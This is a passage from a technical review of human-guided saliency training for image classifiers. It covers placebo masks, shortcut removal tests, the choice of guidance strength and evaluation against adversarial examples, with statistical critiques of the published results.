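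Some of these percentages look precise but mean very little, because the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On irises, CYBORG's AUC was 0.008 above the unguided model's. The standard deviations were 0.020 and 0.018, so with five runs each the standard error of the difference is

√(0.020²/5 + 0.018²/5) ≈ 0.012

The difference of 0.008 is only two-thirds of its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.020 to 0.036, so CYBORG could have made the model slightly worse or noticeably better. Each version would need about 45 runs for a difference this size to equal two standard errors. Because the experiment can't establish that there was a gain, CYBORG's 125%, which is calculated from that gain, doesn't show that reversed maps are better than expert ones.

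SAGE's result on irises is much firmer. Its advantage over the unguided model is about seven standard errors, and the fall from 0.945 to 0.906 with reversed maps is about five. The share of the advantage that remains with reversed maps is still uncertain, because its standard error is about 12 percentage points and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 65%. On X-rays, the fall with reversed maps is 2.7 standard errors, which is borderline with so few runs, and on faces it is only 0.3. The best evidence that SAGE uses the content of the maps therefore comes from one task and one network.

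### Choosing a fair placebo

A reversed mask still contains expert knowledge. If a radiologist outlines a patch of pneumonia, the reversed mask has the same outline, so it still separates the patch from the rest of the lung. Some of the gain that remains with reversed masks could come from this boundary.

Comparing expert masks with reversed ones can overstate the value of the experts' knowledge. In SAGE, reversal swaps z₊ and z₋, so training pushes the model towards what the expert considered irrelevant. If that does harm, the gap between the two results includes the harm from reversed masks as well as the benefit of expert ones. For example, if expert masks add 2 points and reversed masks subtract 3, the gap is 5 points even though the experts' knowledge adds only 2.

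Random masks are usually a cleaner placebo, provided that they resemble the real ones. They should cover the same share of the image, in patches of similar size, with the same number of different masks per image. The number matters because seeing an image with many different parts hidden might help a network, whoever chose the parts. Kittisut and colleagues used the recorded gaze of eight readers to turn 80 X-rays into 5,685 darkened versions, about 71 for each original.

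Redrawing random masks on every pass has a less obvious effect. In a squared-difference loss such as CYBORG's, let h be the random value of a cell, with mean ½ and variance v, and let s be the model's value for that cell. The average penalty is

E[(h − s)²] = (½ − s)² + v

Since v is constant, the penalty pulls every cell towards ½. The random masks therefore act as a uniform grey map, which rewards a model for spreading its attention evenly. Expert maps usually reward concentrated attention, so a comparison with this placebo couldn't separate the effect of where the marks are from the effect of how concentrated they are. Using fixed random patches as the placebo avoids this problem.

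Another placebo is to give each image a real mask from a different image. This preserves anything the masks have in common, such as a tendency to mark the middle of aligned faces, so it tests whether marking each image individually helped. If this placebo works well, the experts may still have contributed through what the masks have in common.

### When a narrower focus is enough

How concentrated the maps are can matter a great deal. In *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, Piland, Czajka and Sweet measured the spread of a class activation map by its entropy:

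H = −Σ s log s

The sum runs over the 49 cells, whose values s add up to 1. A map spread evenly over k cells has entropy log k. The average map of an unguided network had the same entropy as a map spread evenly over about 38 cells. CYBORG reduced this number to 27, and for the human maps it was 20.

The researchers then penalised entropy directly, without specifying where the model should look, and tested the results on fake faces. Mean AUC over ten runs was 0.561 for the unguided network and 0.636 for CYBORG. Minimising entropy gave 0.758, and a gentler penalty on its logarithm gave 0.731. Matching the average entropy of the human maps, which uses only one number from them, gave 0.710. All three methods beat CYBORG, which suggests that much of CYBORG's gain on faces could have come from narrowing the model's focus.

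Combining CYBORG with the gentler penalty raised the AUC to 0.775, so the human maps may have contributed. But this is only 0.017 above the best mask-free result, with a standard error of about 0.011, and the researchers had adjusted the combination's weights. Combining the entropy penalty with random maps would show whether the extra gain came from the human marks.

A mask-free control that damages the model can also make expert guidance look too good. This happened when Boyd and colleagues gave their unguided iris network blurred images. That network's error on the competition's test set was 48.37%, against 16.37% with human-guided blurring. It rejected 93% of genuine irises, so it was barely usable at the competition's fixed threshold. In Crum and Czajka's comparison, human-guided blurring did worse than the ordinary unguided network. The controls should therefore always include an unguided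 model trained in the usual way.

### Where the content of the masks does matter

Expert masks have clearly beaten placebo masks in some experiments, most easily when the masks cover a known shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues tested their six methods for correcting explanations with both correct masks and arbitrary ones, which served as placebos. On digits with planted squares, RRR raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and only 3.3 with arbitrary ones. Adding counterexamples raised it by 20.0 points with correct masks and 0.3 with arbitrary ones. RBR, which penalises explanations based on influential training examples, raised it by 20.2 points with correct masks but lowered it by 22.1 with arbitrary ones.

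A sixth method, CDEP, penalises the contribution of a group of pixels as it passes through the network. On the digits, it gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones. On the pictures of clothing, it kept two-thirds of its gain when the masks were arbitrary. Friedrich and colleagues presume that it fails this check. Without the test using arbitrary masks, CDEP would have looked about as good as the other methods on the digits.

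HINT passed the same test on the digits, gaining 17.7 points with correct masks and 4.1 with arbitrary ones, although its gain on VQA-CPv2 hadn't depended on the cues. The difference is probably due to where the shortcut is. In the digits, the shortcut is a visible square, so guiding the model towards the digit leads it away from the square. In VQA-CPv2, the shortcut is in the words, so no mark on the photograph can identify it. A method that passes a placebo test on one task therefore needs retesting on tasks with a different kind of shortcut.

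Better use of the marks can also produce a real benefit in question answering. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined four training goals that use masks:

- The model should answer correctly when it sees only the relevant regions.
- It should be uncertain when it sees only the irrelevant ones.
- The irrelevant regions should have little influence in its saliency map.
- The map as a whole should match the human one.

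They tested the combination on three datasets in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. The mask-free control hides randomly chosen regions during training, choosing new ones each time.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random hiding, no masks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, real masks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
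| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With real masks, VisFIS significantly outperformed both mask-free versions on every dataset. It also raised accuracy on questions that resembled the training data, so it did not merely replace one set of learned habits with another. The researchers also retested HINT and SCR and found no significant gain over the better mask-free model.

The measured benefit depends on the control. On CLEVR-XAI, real masks beat random ones by 10.5 points, but the model did worse with random masks than with no guidance. The 4.7-point advantage over random hiding is a better estimate of what the masks' content added. The CLEVR-XAI masks are also unusually good, because a program generated the scenes and the relevant objects are therefore known exactly. Only VQA-HAT has marks made by people, who removed blur from the parts of a photograph they needed to see,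 and the advantage there was about 1.9 points.

Replacing the real masks with random ones in one goal at a time showed which parts of VisFIS depended on the masks' content. With random masks in the first goal, accuracy on CLEVR-XAI fell from 43.8% to 36.7%, the level of the unguided model. With random masks in the third goal, which closely resembles the RRR penalty, accuracy was 44.2%. So a method can pass the placebo test as a whole even though one of its penalties works equally well with meaningless marks. A developer could leave the experts' marks out of that penalty with no apparent loss of accuracy.

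Ying and colleagues also looked for an easier check. They scored their models on whether the answers depended on the relevant regions and not on the irrelevant ones, then used these scores to predict accuracy on the shifted questions. Accuracy on familiar questions alone correlated with accuracy on the shifted ones at 0.86, and adding the scores didn't improve the prediction. These scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing a model on shifted data with placebo controls.

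A placebo test may also fail because of how the model received the marks. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models usually work from a list of objects detected by another program, and that this list is often wrong. In their GQA data, the list correctly included all the relevant objects for only 30% of training questions. Matching marks to objects by overlap alone, the usual method, selected an average of 5.4 objects per question when only 2.6 were relevant.

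They corrected the training lists and tested the models on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The unguided model scored 62.5%. With marks matched only by overlap, HINT scored 63.4% and VisFIS 66.4%. When the marks also had to match the object's identity, HINT scored 64.2% and VisFIS 68.8%. More accurate marks gave larger gains, which would be surprising if the penalties only regularised the model. The same corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the questions often require common sense and it is harder to say which objects are relevant.

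## Testing the model when the shortcut is removed or reversed

Placebo masks can show that the experts' marks caused an improvement, but an improved model may still rely on a shortcut. To check for this, a developer can train the model on data in which a known shortcut predicts the label, then remove or reverse the shortcut in the test data and see how far performance falls.

### How the test works

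Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, 2024) trained classifiers to distinguish three dog breeds. They had added a shape to the background of every training photograph: a triangle for pugs, a circle for Tibetan mastiffs and a square for Pekingese. One test set kept these shapes, a second had no shapes, and a third paired each shape with the wrong breed. Of 201 test photographs, an unguided network classified 192 correctly with the usual shapes, 89 with no shapes and 10 with the wrong ones.

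Besides the usual unguided baseline, this test needs a model trained on data without the shortcut, which shows roughly how well the guided model could do if guidance removed the problem completely. The share of the lost performance that guidance recovers is then

share recovered = (guided − unguided) / (trained without the shortcut − unguided)

where all three scores come from test data in which the shortcut no longer helps. Scores of 0.60 for the unguided model, 0.75 for the guided one and 0.90 for the one trained without the shortcut give a share of one half.

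Reversing the shortcut makes leftover reliance easier to detect than randomising it does. In a two-class task, a random shortcut agrees with the label in half the images and disagrees in the other half, so accuracy lies midway between the intact and reversed results. In the earlier linear example with λ = 1, accuracy was 98% with the shortcut intact and 50% with it reversed, so it would be 74% with the shortcut random. The drop is therefore 48 points with reversal and 24 with randomising. Real shortcuts probably weaken more often than they reverse, so a reversed test is better for detecting reliance than for predicting performance. If the shortcut is deleted instead, the edited images may look unlike anything in the training data, which could cause part of the drop.

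### A task where better maps meant better accuracy

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared an unguided network, ResNet-18, with five ways of using masks. One was RRR. Another, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, s₀ and s₁, outside the relevant region:

λ · ‖(1 − m) · ∂|s₀ − s₁|/∂x‖

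Here m is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside it. RRR uses the sum of the log probabilities instead. If the two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p, the slope of that sum with respect to the difference in scores is 1 − 2p, up to its sign. This slope is zero at p = 0.5, so when a model gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities for an image, RRR barely penalizes it, even if the shortcut strongly affects its scores, while GradMask still does.

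The other three methods don't use saliency maps. Each relies on a copy of the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff, short for "activation difference", penalises the distance between the network's embeddings of the original and the copy:

L = prediction error + λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖

where o(x) is the embedding of image x. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two kinds of embedding apart, and trains the classifier to defeat it. The simplest method, Masked, trains only on the shuffled copies and sees full images for the first time in the test.

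In an artificial task, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. Training images with one cross had a small box in the bottom left corner, and those with two had it in the bottom right. The validation and test images reversed these positions. The unguided network learned to use the box and had an AUC of about 0, so it ranked almost every pair of test images the wrong way round. Masked, ActDiff and the adversarial method solved the task, though the adversarial method was much harder to train. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from following the box, but their training was unstable and never reached full performance.

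Across the runs, models whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally had higher AUCs. Masked was an exception because it did well on the reversed images even though its maps still highlighted the box.

### Two shortcuts in chest X-rays

This relationship did not hold on medical images. In the first X-ray task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was the source of the image. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the PadChest collection and 10% from the NIH's. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient, either front to back or back to front. The training set had the same 90–10 split. In both tasks, the validation and test sets reversed the split.

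Viviano and colleagues also trained and tested each method on versions of the tasks without the shortcut. The table gives mean AUC over ten seeds. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the highlighted part of the input-gradient map, divided by the area they cover together.

| Training | Site shortcut, AUC | Overlap | No site shortcut, AUC | View shortcut, AUC | Overlap | No view shortcut, AUC |
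|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

On the site task, GradMask recovered about 17% of the lost AUC and ActDiff about 13%. These shares are approximate because the 0.93 AUC comes from a test set in which the condition was equally common at both sites. The gains are only 2.2 and 1.6 standard errors, so neither is firmly established. ActDiff's maps improved far more than its AUC. The masks probably limited what guidance could achieve. Every image had the same circular mask, which excluded only the edges, but traces of the hospital can be almost anywhere in an X-ray.

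On the view task, the unguided model's AUC of 0.20 was far below chance, so it was relying heavily on the shortcut. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, recovering about 86% of the loss, but its maps overlapped slightly less with the experts' boxes than the unguided model's did. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Choosing between ActDiff and GradMask by their maps would therefore have meant choosing the model with the lower AUC.

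The search for good settings chose a penalty strength of 0.0001 for RRR on both shortcuts, the weakest it allowed, so RRR's low AUC on the site task may have more to do with other settings, such as the learning rate, than with the penalty. A further run with a strength of 1 also failed to beat the unguided model, although it used less suitable validation data.

A follow-up experiment also raises doubts about ActDiff's success. Viviano and colleagues repeated the search but allowed much weaker penalties, and it chose a strength of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for the view task. Even with this tiny penalty, the AUC was 0.71. They suspect that even such small values have a strong effect on this dataset, but it is hard to see how a term multiplied by about a trillionth could matter.

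ActDiff's learning rate was also almost 600 times lower than the unguided model's, although the search for the unguided model's settings had covered rates that low. The gain could also be a side effect of passing the shuffled copies through the network, which may, for example, change the running averages the network uses to scale its activations. Training ActDiff with a penalty strength of exactly zero would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

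Some methods performed worse than the unguided model when there was no shortcut to remove. ActDiff's AUC was 0.30 lower on the site task and 0.16 lower on the view task, and Masked fell to chance on the view task. The wider search raised ActDiff's AUC to 0.93 on the site task by almost switching the penalty off, but to only 0.61 on the view task. GradMask and RRR stayed within 0.01 of the unguided model on both tasks. The methods that helped most with the view shortcut were therefore also the riskiest to use without evidence of a shortcut.

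Viviano and colleagues suggest that masks may have a limited effect because a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so a detector learned from inside the mask can still respond to similar patterns outside it. The network can also still use shortcuts inside the mask. They caution that their medical tests used small samples and large shifts, so the results don't rule out a link between good maps and good generalisation in other settings.

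### Accuracy, reliance, plausibility and fidelity

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses a dataset built to control both the object and the shortcut. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing from ten categories onto everyday photographs, so they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the object. The shortcuts included a coloured square in the upper left corner, the type of background photograph, and a colour cast over the whole image.

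In the training images, the shortcut matched the category 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. One test set had the same rate as the training images. The other had random shortcuts, which matched 10% of the time because there were ten categories. At the 95% setting, a model that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random starting values and a vision transformer that had already been trained on everyday photographs. They tested the four goals of VisFIS separately and together. Sufficiency adds training images with the background blanked out. Uncertainty adds images with the object covered and trains the model to be unsure about them. The other two goals constrain the model's explanation. Invariance keeps the saliency map off the background, and Alignment matches the map to the object's mask.

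On the random-shortcut test, Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6. Sufficiency helped most clearly with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the category. It helped less with the colour cast, because blanking out the background leaves the tint on the object. Uncertainty rarely helped. Without a planted shortcut, none of the goals produced a notable gain. The vision transformer showed the same pattern, but it did better without guidance and had less room to improve.

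Many of these gains came with lower accuracy on the test that kept the shortcut. Some loss is expected, because a model that stops using a helpful shortcut should be less accurate while the shortcut still works. Combining all four goals improved some results with the square, but it often lowered accuracy further on the test that kept the shortcut and didn't reliably preserve the best gains from individual goals. The researchers reused the best strength for each goal without searching for a good combination, so the full method might do better with more tuning.

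To measure reliance directly, the researchers showed the models two kinds of edited image. One had only the object, on a plain background, and the other had only the shortcut, which always matched the correct category. They calculated

Φ = accuracy with only the object − accuracy with only the shortcut

so a positive value means that the model does better with the object. Unguided ResNet-18 models did better with only the square than with only the object at all three match rates. With backgrounds and colour casts, they increasingly favoured the shortcut as it became more predictive. Sufficiency gave the most reliable shift towards the object, especially with squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on both kinds of image, which is hard to count as better use of the object.

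This measure somewhat favours Sufficiency, because that method trains on the same kind of object-only images used in the test, so its higher accuracy on them may partly reflect familiarity. The drop in accuracy on images showing only the shortcut is better evidence that the model relied less on the shortcut.

The researchers measured plausibility as the share of the saliency map that falls inside the object's mask. Invariance and Alignment raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, far more than they improved accuracy. Sufficiency improved plausibility only modestly, even where it did most to change the model's behavior.

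For fidelity, they tested whether each map ranked pixels by how much they affected the answer. They blanked out 5% of the pixels at a time, once starting with those the map ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. M_i is 1 if the model keeps its original answer after step i of the first sequence and 0 if it doesn't, and L_i is the same for the second sequence. The score over n steps is

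DDS = Σ (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

A map scores well if removing its highest-ranked pixels quickly changes the model's answer and removing its lowest-ranked pixels doesn't. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight, so with 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

Invariance and Alignment raised fidelity for some gradient-based maps, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered fidelity for ResNet-18. When the background matched the category 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance but lowered fidelity for all six explanation methods. When the square matched the category 95% of the time, the combined method improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but also lowered fidelity.

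The researchers think training moved the maps towards the object more than it changed the decisions. The unguided model could score better on fidelity because its maps correctly highlighted the square it relied on.

Plausibility and fidelity may still be informative together. Ying and colleagues compared individual predictions and found that accuracy was higher when an explanation was both plausible and faithful, but not when it was plausible and unfaithful. This correlation across examples doesn't imply that training a model to give plausible explanations will make it more accurate.

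### Choosing the strength of guidance

The gains reported in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* are probably overstated. According to the main text, the researchers tried five strengths for each goal, chose the one with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test, and reported its accuracy on that same test. An appendix contradicts this and describes tuning on the validation set.

Choosing the best of five noisy results produces an apparent gain even if guidance does nothing. The largest of five independent, normally distributed values averages 1.16 standard deviations above their true mean. If the measured accuracies had a standard deviation of one point, the best of five useless settings would look about 1.2 points better than it was. That would account for most of the 1.6-point gain from constraining explanations.

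Researchers often choose model settings using the shifted test set. VQA-CP, the benchmark on which HINT and SCR showed their best-known gains, has no official validation set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all methods evaluated on VQA-CP used the test set to choose between models, and that very simple methods designed to exploit the benchmark could beat published results.

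*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how much the choice of validation data matters for methods that train on data from several sources so that they work on a new one. These methods don't use expert marks, but they face the same problem of choosing settings for an unknown shift. The table shows accuracy on digits whose colour is a shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training source.

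| Data used to choose the settings | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's lead of almost 12 points appeared only when the researchers used images from the test source to choose its settings. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, and none beat standard training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings and clearly label results that depend on access to the test source.

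The earlier linear example shows why ordinary validation data lead to too little guidance. Suppose the shortcut is reversed in a fraction q of the validation images. Accuracy on them is then

(1 − q) · (accuracy with the shortcut intact) + q · (accuracy with it reversed)

When q is 0, λ = 0 is the best of the example's three strengths, so a developer would switch guidance off. Once q passes about 4%, λ = 1 is best, and above about 26%, λ = 9 is best. The validation data don't have to match the future exactly, but the shortcut has to fail in enough of them.

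Viviano and colleagues saw the same problem with X-rays. In their main experiments, the validation and test sets both reversed the shortcut, which a developer could rarely arrange. They then trained models with the original 90–10 split in both the training and validation sets. They couldn't use this validation set to choose how strongly to apply the guidance, so they set every strength to 1. On the view task, ActDiff had an AUC of 0.83 on the validation set but only 0.33 on the reversed test set, where the unguided model had 0.37. Some guidance methods still helped on the site task, where the AUC was 0.64 without guidance, 0.74 with GradMask and 0.78 with Masked.

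They advise taking validation data from a different environment, and add that the developer doesn't need to know exactly how it differs. The clinical experiments in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) included a similar option, in which one environment was used only for choosing settings. In some of those experiments, the strength of the shortcut in that environment was between its strengths in the training and test environments.

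A developer with data from three hospitals could train on two of them at each candidate strength, test on the third, and repeat this until each hospital had been the test set. The developer would then train a final model on all three, using the strength with the best average test result. This works if a new hospital differs from these three in much the same way that they differ from each other. It can also lead to worse settings than ordinary validation, as it did on the coloured digits.

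The validation set also needs enough images in which the shortcut fails. In the main experiments of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), validation sets had 200 images, with only two in each group where the shortcut failed. The main measure was average group accuracy, the mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a single image could change a small group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. A model that classifies 80% of such images correctly would get both right 64% of the time, and one that classifies only half correctly would do so 25% of the time.

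Delzer and Bender concluded that such small groups make the choice of settings unreliable. With 100 images per group, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points, which is precise enough to rule out poor settings but not to separate similar ones. The rare images are also hard to find. They used a tool that groups images by their saliency maps, and only 20% of its labels were correct for one small group of faces with a watermark.

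If no shifted data are available, an expert can help check the model instead. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, a program edits an image just enough to change the model's answer, and the expert decides whether the true class has changed too. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that the expert says changed the true class. It should rise as the model stops using shortcuts, so it could help compare settings without data from a second hospital. However, it depends on the image editor, which may not reveal every shortcut.

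After choosing a strength, the developer needs new data for the final test, ideally from several sources. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) compared the accuracy researchers got by choosing settings on familiar data with the accuracy they got by choosing them on the test data. The difference shrank with more test sources, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit several sources.

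### Which shortcuts guidance removes

Bassi and colleagues showed that constraining a model's explanations can completely remove some shortcuts. Their method, ISNet, penalises the model when the background contributes to its output score. It measures that contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the parts of each layer, working backwards from the output to the pixels. They also tried a version with simpler explanation maps, made by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

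The three numbers in each table cell are macro F1 with the background shapes intact, removed and swapped. The relevant region was the lungs in the COVID-19 task and the face in the face task.

| Training | Dog breeds | COVID-19 X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.93 / 0.42 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.64 / 0.40 |
| RRR | 0.85 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.56 |
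| ISNet, simpler maps | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| ISNet | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.81 |

An unguided model trained without the shapes scored 0.56 on dogs, 0.55 on COVID-19 and 0.80 on faces. ISNet matched or beat these scores and was unaffected by the shapes, while RRR reduced their influence without removing it. One likely reason is that RRR's gradients describe the model only very close to each training image. A stable score isn't enough, because the face model trained with simpler maps was unaffected by the shapes but had also learned much less about faces.

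For COVID-19, ISNet's lead over the model trained without the planted shapes needs a different explanation. The X-rays already contained natural shortcuts because images of different conditions came from different collections. A model trained without the planted shapes is a fair reference only if the data contain no other shortcuts. On COVID-19 X-rays from outside hospitals, ISNet had a macro F1 of 0.77, against 0.55 for both the unguided model and RRR. For tuberculosis, its AUC on outside images was 0.81, against 0.58 for the unguided model and 0.73 for RRR. The published uncertainties for the COVID-19 results reflect the choice of test images but not variation between training runs, so the exact size of these advantages is uncertain.

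Guidance by region works best against shortcuts that lie entirely outside the marked area, such as Bassi and colleagues' shapes or a coloured square in the corner. It works less well against a colour cast or a hospital's scanning traces, because these also affect the pixels that the model should use. It is least suited to a shortcut that is a property of the object itself.

One of Delzer and Bender's datasets, a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, contains a natural example of this last kind. The correct way to tell the stages apart is by the number of cell layers, but follicles at the later stage are usually larger, and size alone would correctly classify about 82% of the images. The unguided classifier learned to rely on size even though the surrounding tissue was already covered, because masking the area around a follicle doesn't hide its size.

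CFKD can handle such a shortcut because the expert judges a change to the image and doesn't have to mark a location. If enlarging a follicle changes the model's answer, the expert can point out that the stage hasn't changed, and the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective of the five methods they compared, though it is still difficult to use with more than two classes.

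## Resistance to adversarial examples and image corruption

Guidance about where to look gives no general protection against adversarial examples, because an attacker can change pixels inside the region that the expert marked. The size of the change, ε, is usually the limit on how much any one pixel may differ from the original. On the common brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε = 1 allows every pixel to become up to one step brighter or darker, which people can hardly see. Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1, where the same change is 1/255, or about 0.004.

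An invented example shows how such small changes add up. Suppose an expert marks 10,000 pixels and guidance works perfectly, so the model ignores all the others. The model multiplies each marked pixel by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 50 steps, the total has a standard deviation of 0.001 × 50 × √10,000 = 5. An attacker who moves every pixel one step in the harmful direction shifts the total by

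ε · Σ|w_i| = 1 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

This shift is two standard deviations, enough to reverse most answers. If the model had used all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, with weights of the same size, the shift would have been about 50. Human guidance can therefore reduce the number of pixels an attacker can exploit, but those that remain may still be enough to change the answer.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on human maps of everyday photographs. People had marked the parts that helped them recognise the object in nearly 200,000 images, and an explanation penalty made the networks' input gradients resemble those maps. The researchers then searched for the smallest change to each image that altered the network's answer. In the guided networks, these changes fell on features that people use, such as a monkey's face, and left the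 rest of the image alone.

Guidance increased the size of the changes needed to fool the network. For a guided ResNet-50, the average distance between the original and altered images was 14.69, compared with 23.95 for one trained specifically to resist attacks, though the guided network was about 14% more accurate on unaltered images. Linsley and colleagues argue that changes to features people rely on are easier to notice and may mislead people too, which would make an attack less useful. But their search for altered images took only three steps, so smaller changes may also fool both networks.

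### Adversarial training and weak attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, the program searches for the most harmful change δ within the limit, and the model then learns from the altered image:

minimise the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the prediction error and the maximum is over all permitted changes. Unlike training that alters only the irrelevant regions, this method also covers changes to the marked region. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

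Researchers measure robustness by attacking the test images and counting how many the model still gets right. The result is an upper limit on true robustness, because another attack might find a harmful change that this one missed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction given by the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and usually causes more errors.

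Both can fail because of gradient masking. A network's output can be flat at the test image and steep nearby, so the gradient gives the attack no useful direction even though a small change to the image would cause an error. AutoAttack, a widely used test, reduces this risk by combining four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

Measured robustness depends on the attack, even for well-defended networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 that classified 71.0% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 4, its accuracy on the same 1,000 images was 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks can be much larger for a defence that hides its gradients.

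A sound evaluation reports accuracy on unaltered images and at several values of ε, and states the scale of ε. It names the attacks and their number of steps, includes one that needs no gradients, and lets the attacks change the whole image. An attack may be faulty if many steps do less damage than one, or if accuracy doesn't fall to about zero when ε is very large. A guided model should also be compared with one trained adversarially without guidance. Attacking the marked and unmarked regions separately would show where the remaining weakness lies.

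### Saliency-guided training without experts

Some research on "saliency-guided training" involves no human guidance at all. The name comes from *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), which introduced a method for producing cleaner saliency maps. The program ranks the pixels by the model's own gradients, replaces those with the lowest values with random ones, and trains the model to give similar outputs for the original and altered images:

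L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x))

Here x̃ is the altered image, KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether this also protects against attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 27.88%. A network trained with 30% of the pixels replaced was still 51.79% accurate, and one trained with half replaced was 44.29% accurate. The gain was about 20 percentage points under PGD and about 30 under a third gradient-based attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gain under FGSM was more than 20 points at ε = 0.025.

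These gains can't be credited to experts, because no expert chose the pixels. The method can also preserve a shortcut. If a network relies on a grey square in the corner of a digit image, its gradients there are likely to be large, so the program leaves the square in place. The gains may come just from training on images with random noise in some pixels, which makes the method a useful mask-free control for human-guided training.

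The size of the gains is also uncertain. All three attacks use gradients, and Guesmi and colleagues don't report how many steps PGD took. Their comparison with adversarial training is particularly hard to trust because the adversarially trained network did worse than a network with no defence, scoring 8.33% against 16.36% under PGD at ε = 0.2. The saliency-guided network scored 49.08%, and a version also trained on adversarial examples scored 55.69%. The paper's results also contradict earlier findings by Karkehabadi and colleagues.

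Readers can't always tell from a paper's title whether people supplied the saliency maps. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) builds on the gradient-based method for medical images. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses saliency maps to imitate adversarial training, but can also use bounding boxes or object outlines when a dataset includes them.

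### Human outlines in adversarial training

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, used human masks to reduce the cost of adversarial training. Their method, SIP-AT, is based on the idea that adversarial training removes fragile features that are nevertheless useful for recognising an object. It therefore leaves the important region unaltered during training:

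δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

The mask M is 1 for pixels that people marked as important and 0 for the rest, and training alters only the unmarked pixels. The model therefore gets less training in resisting changes to the marked pixels.

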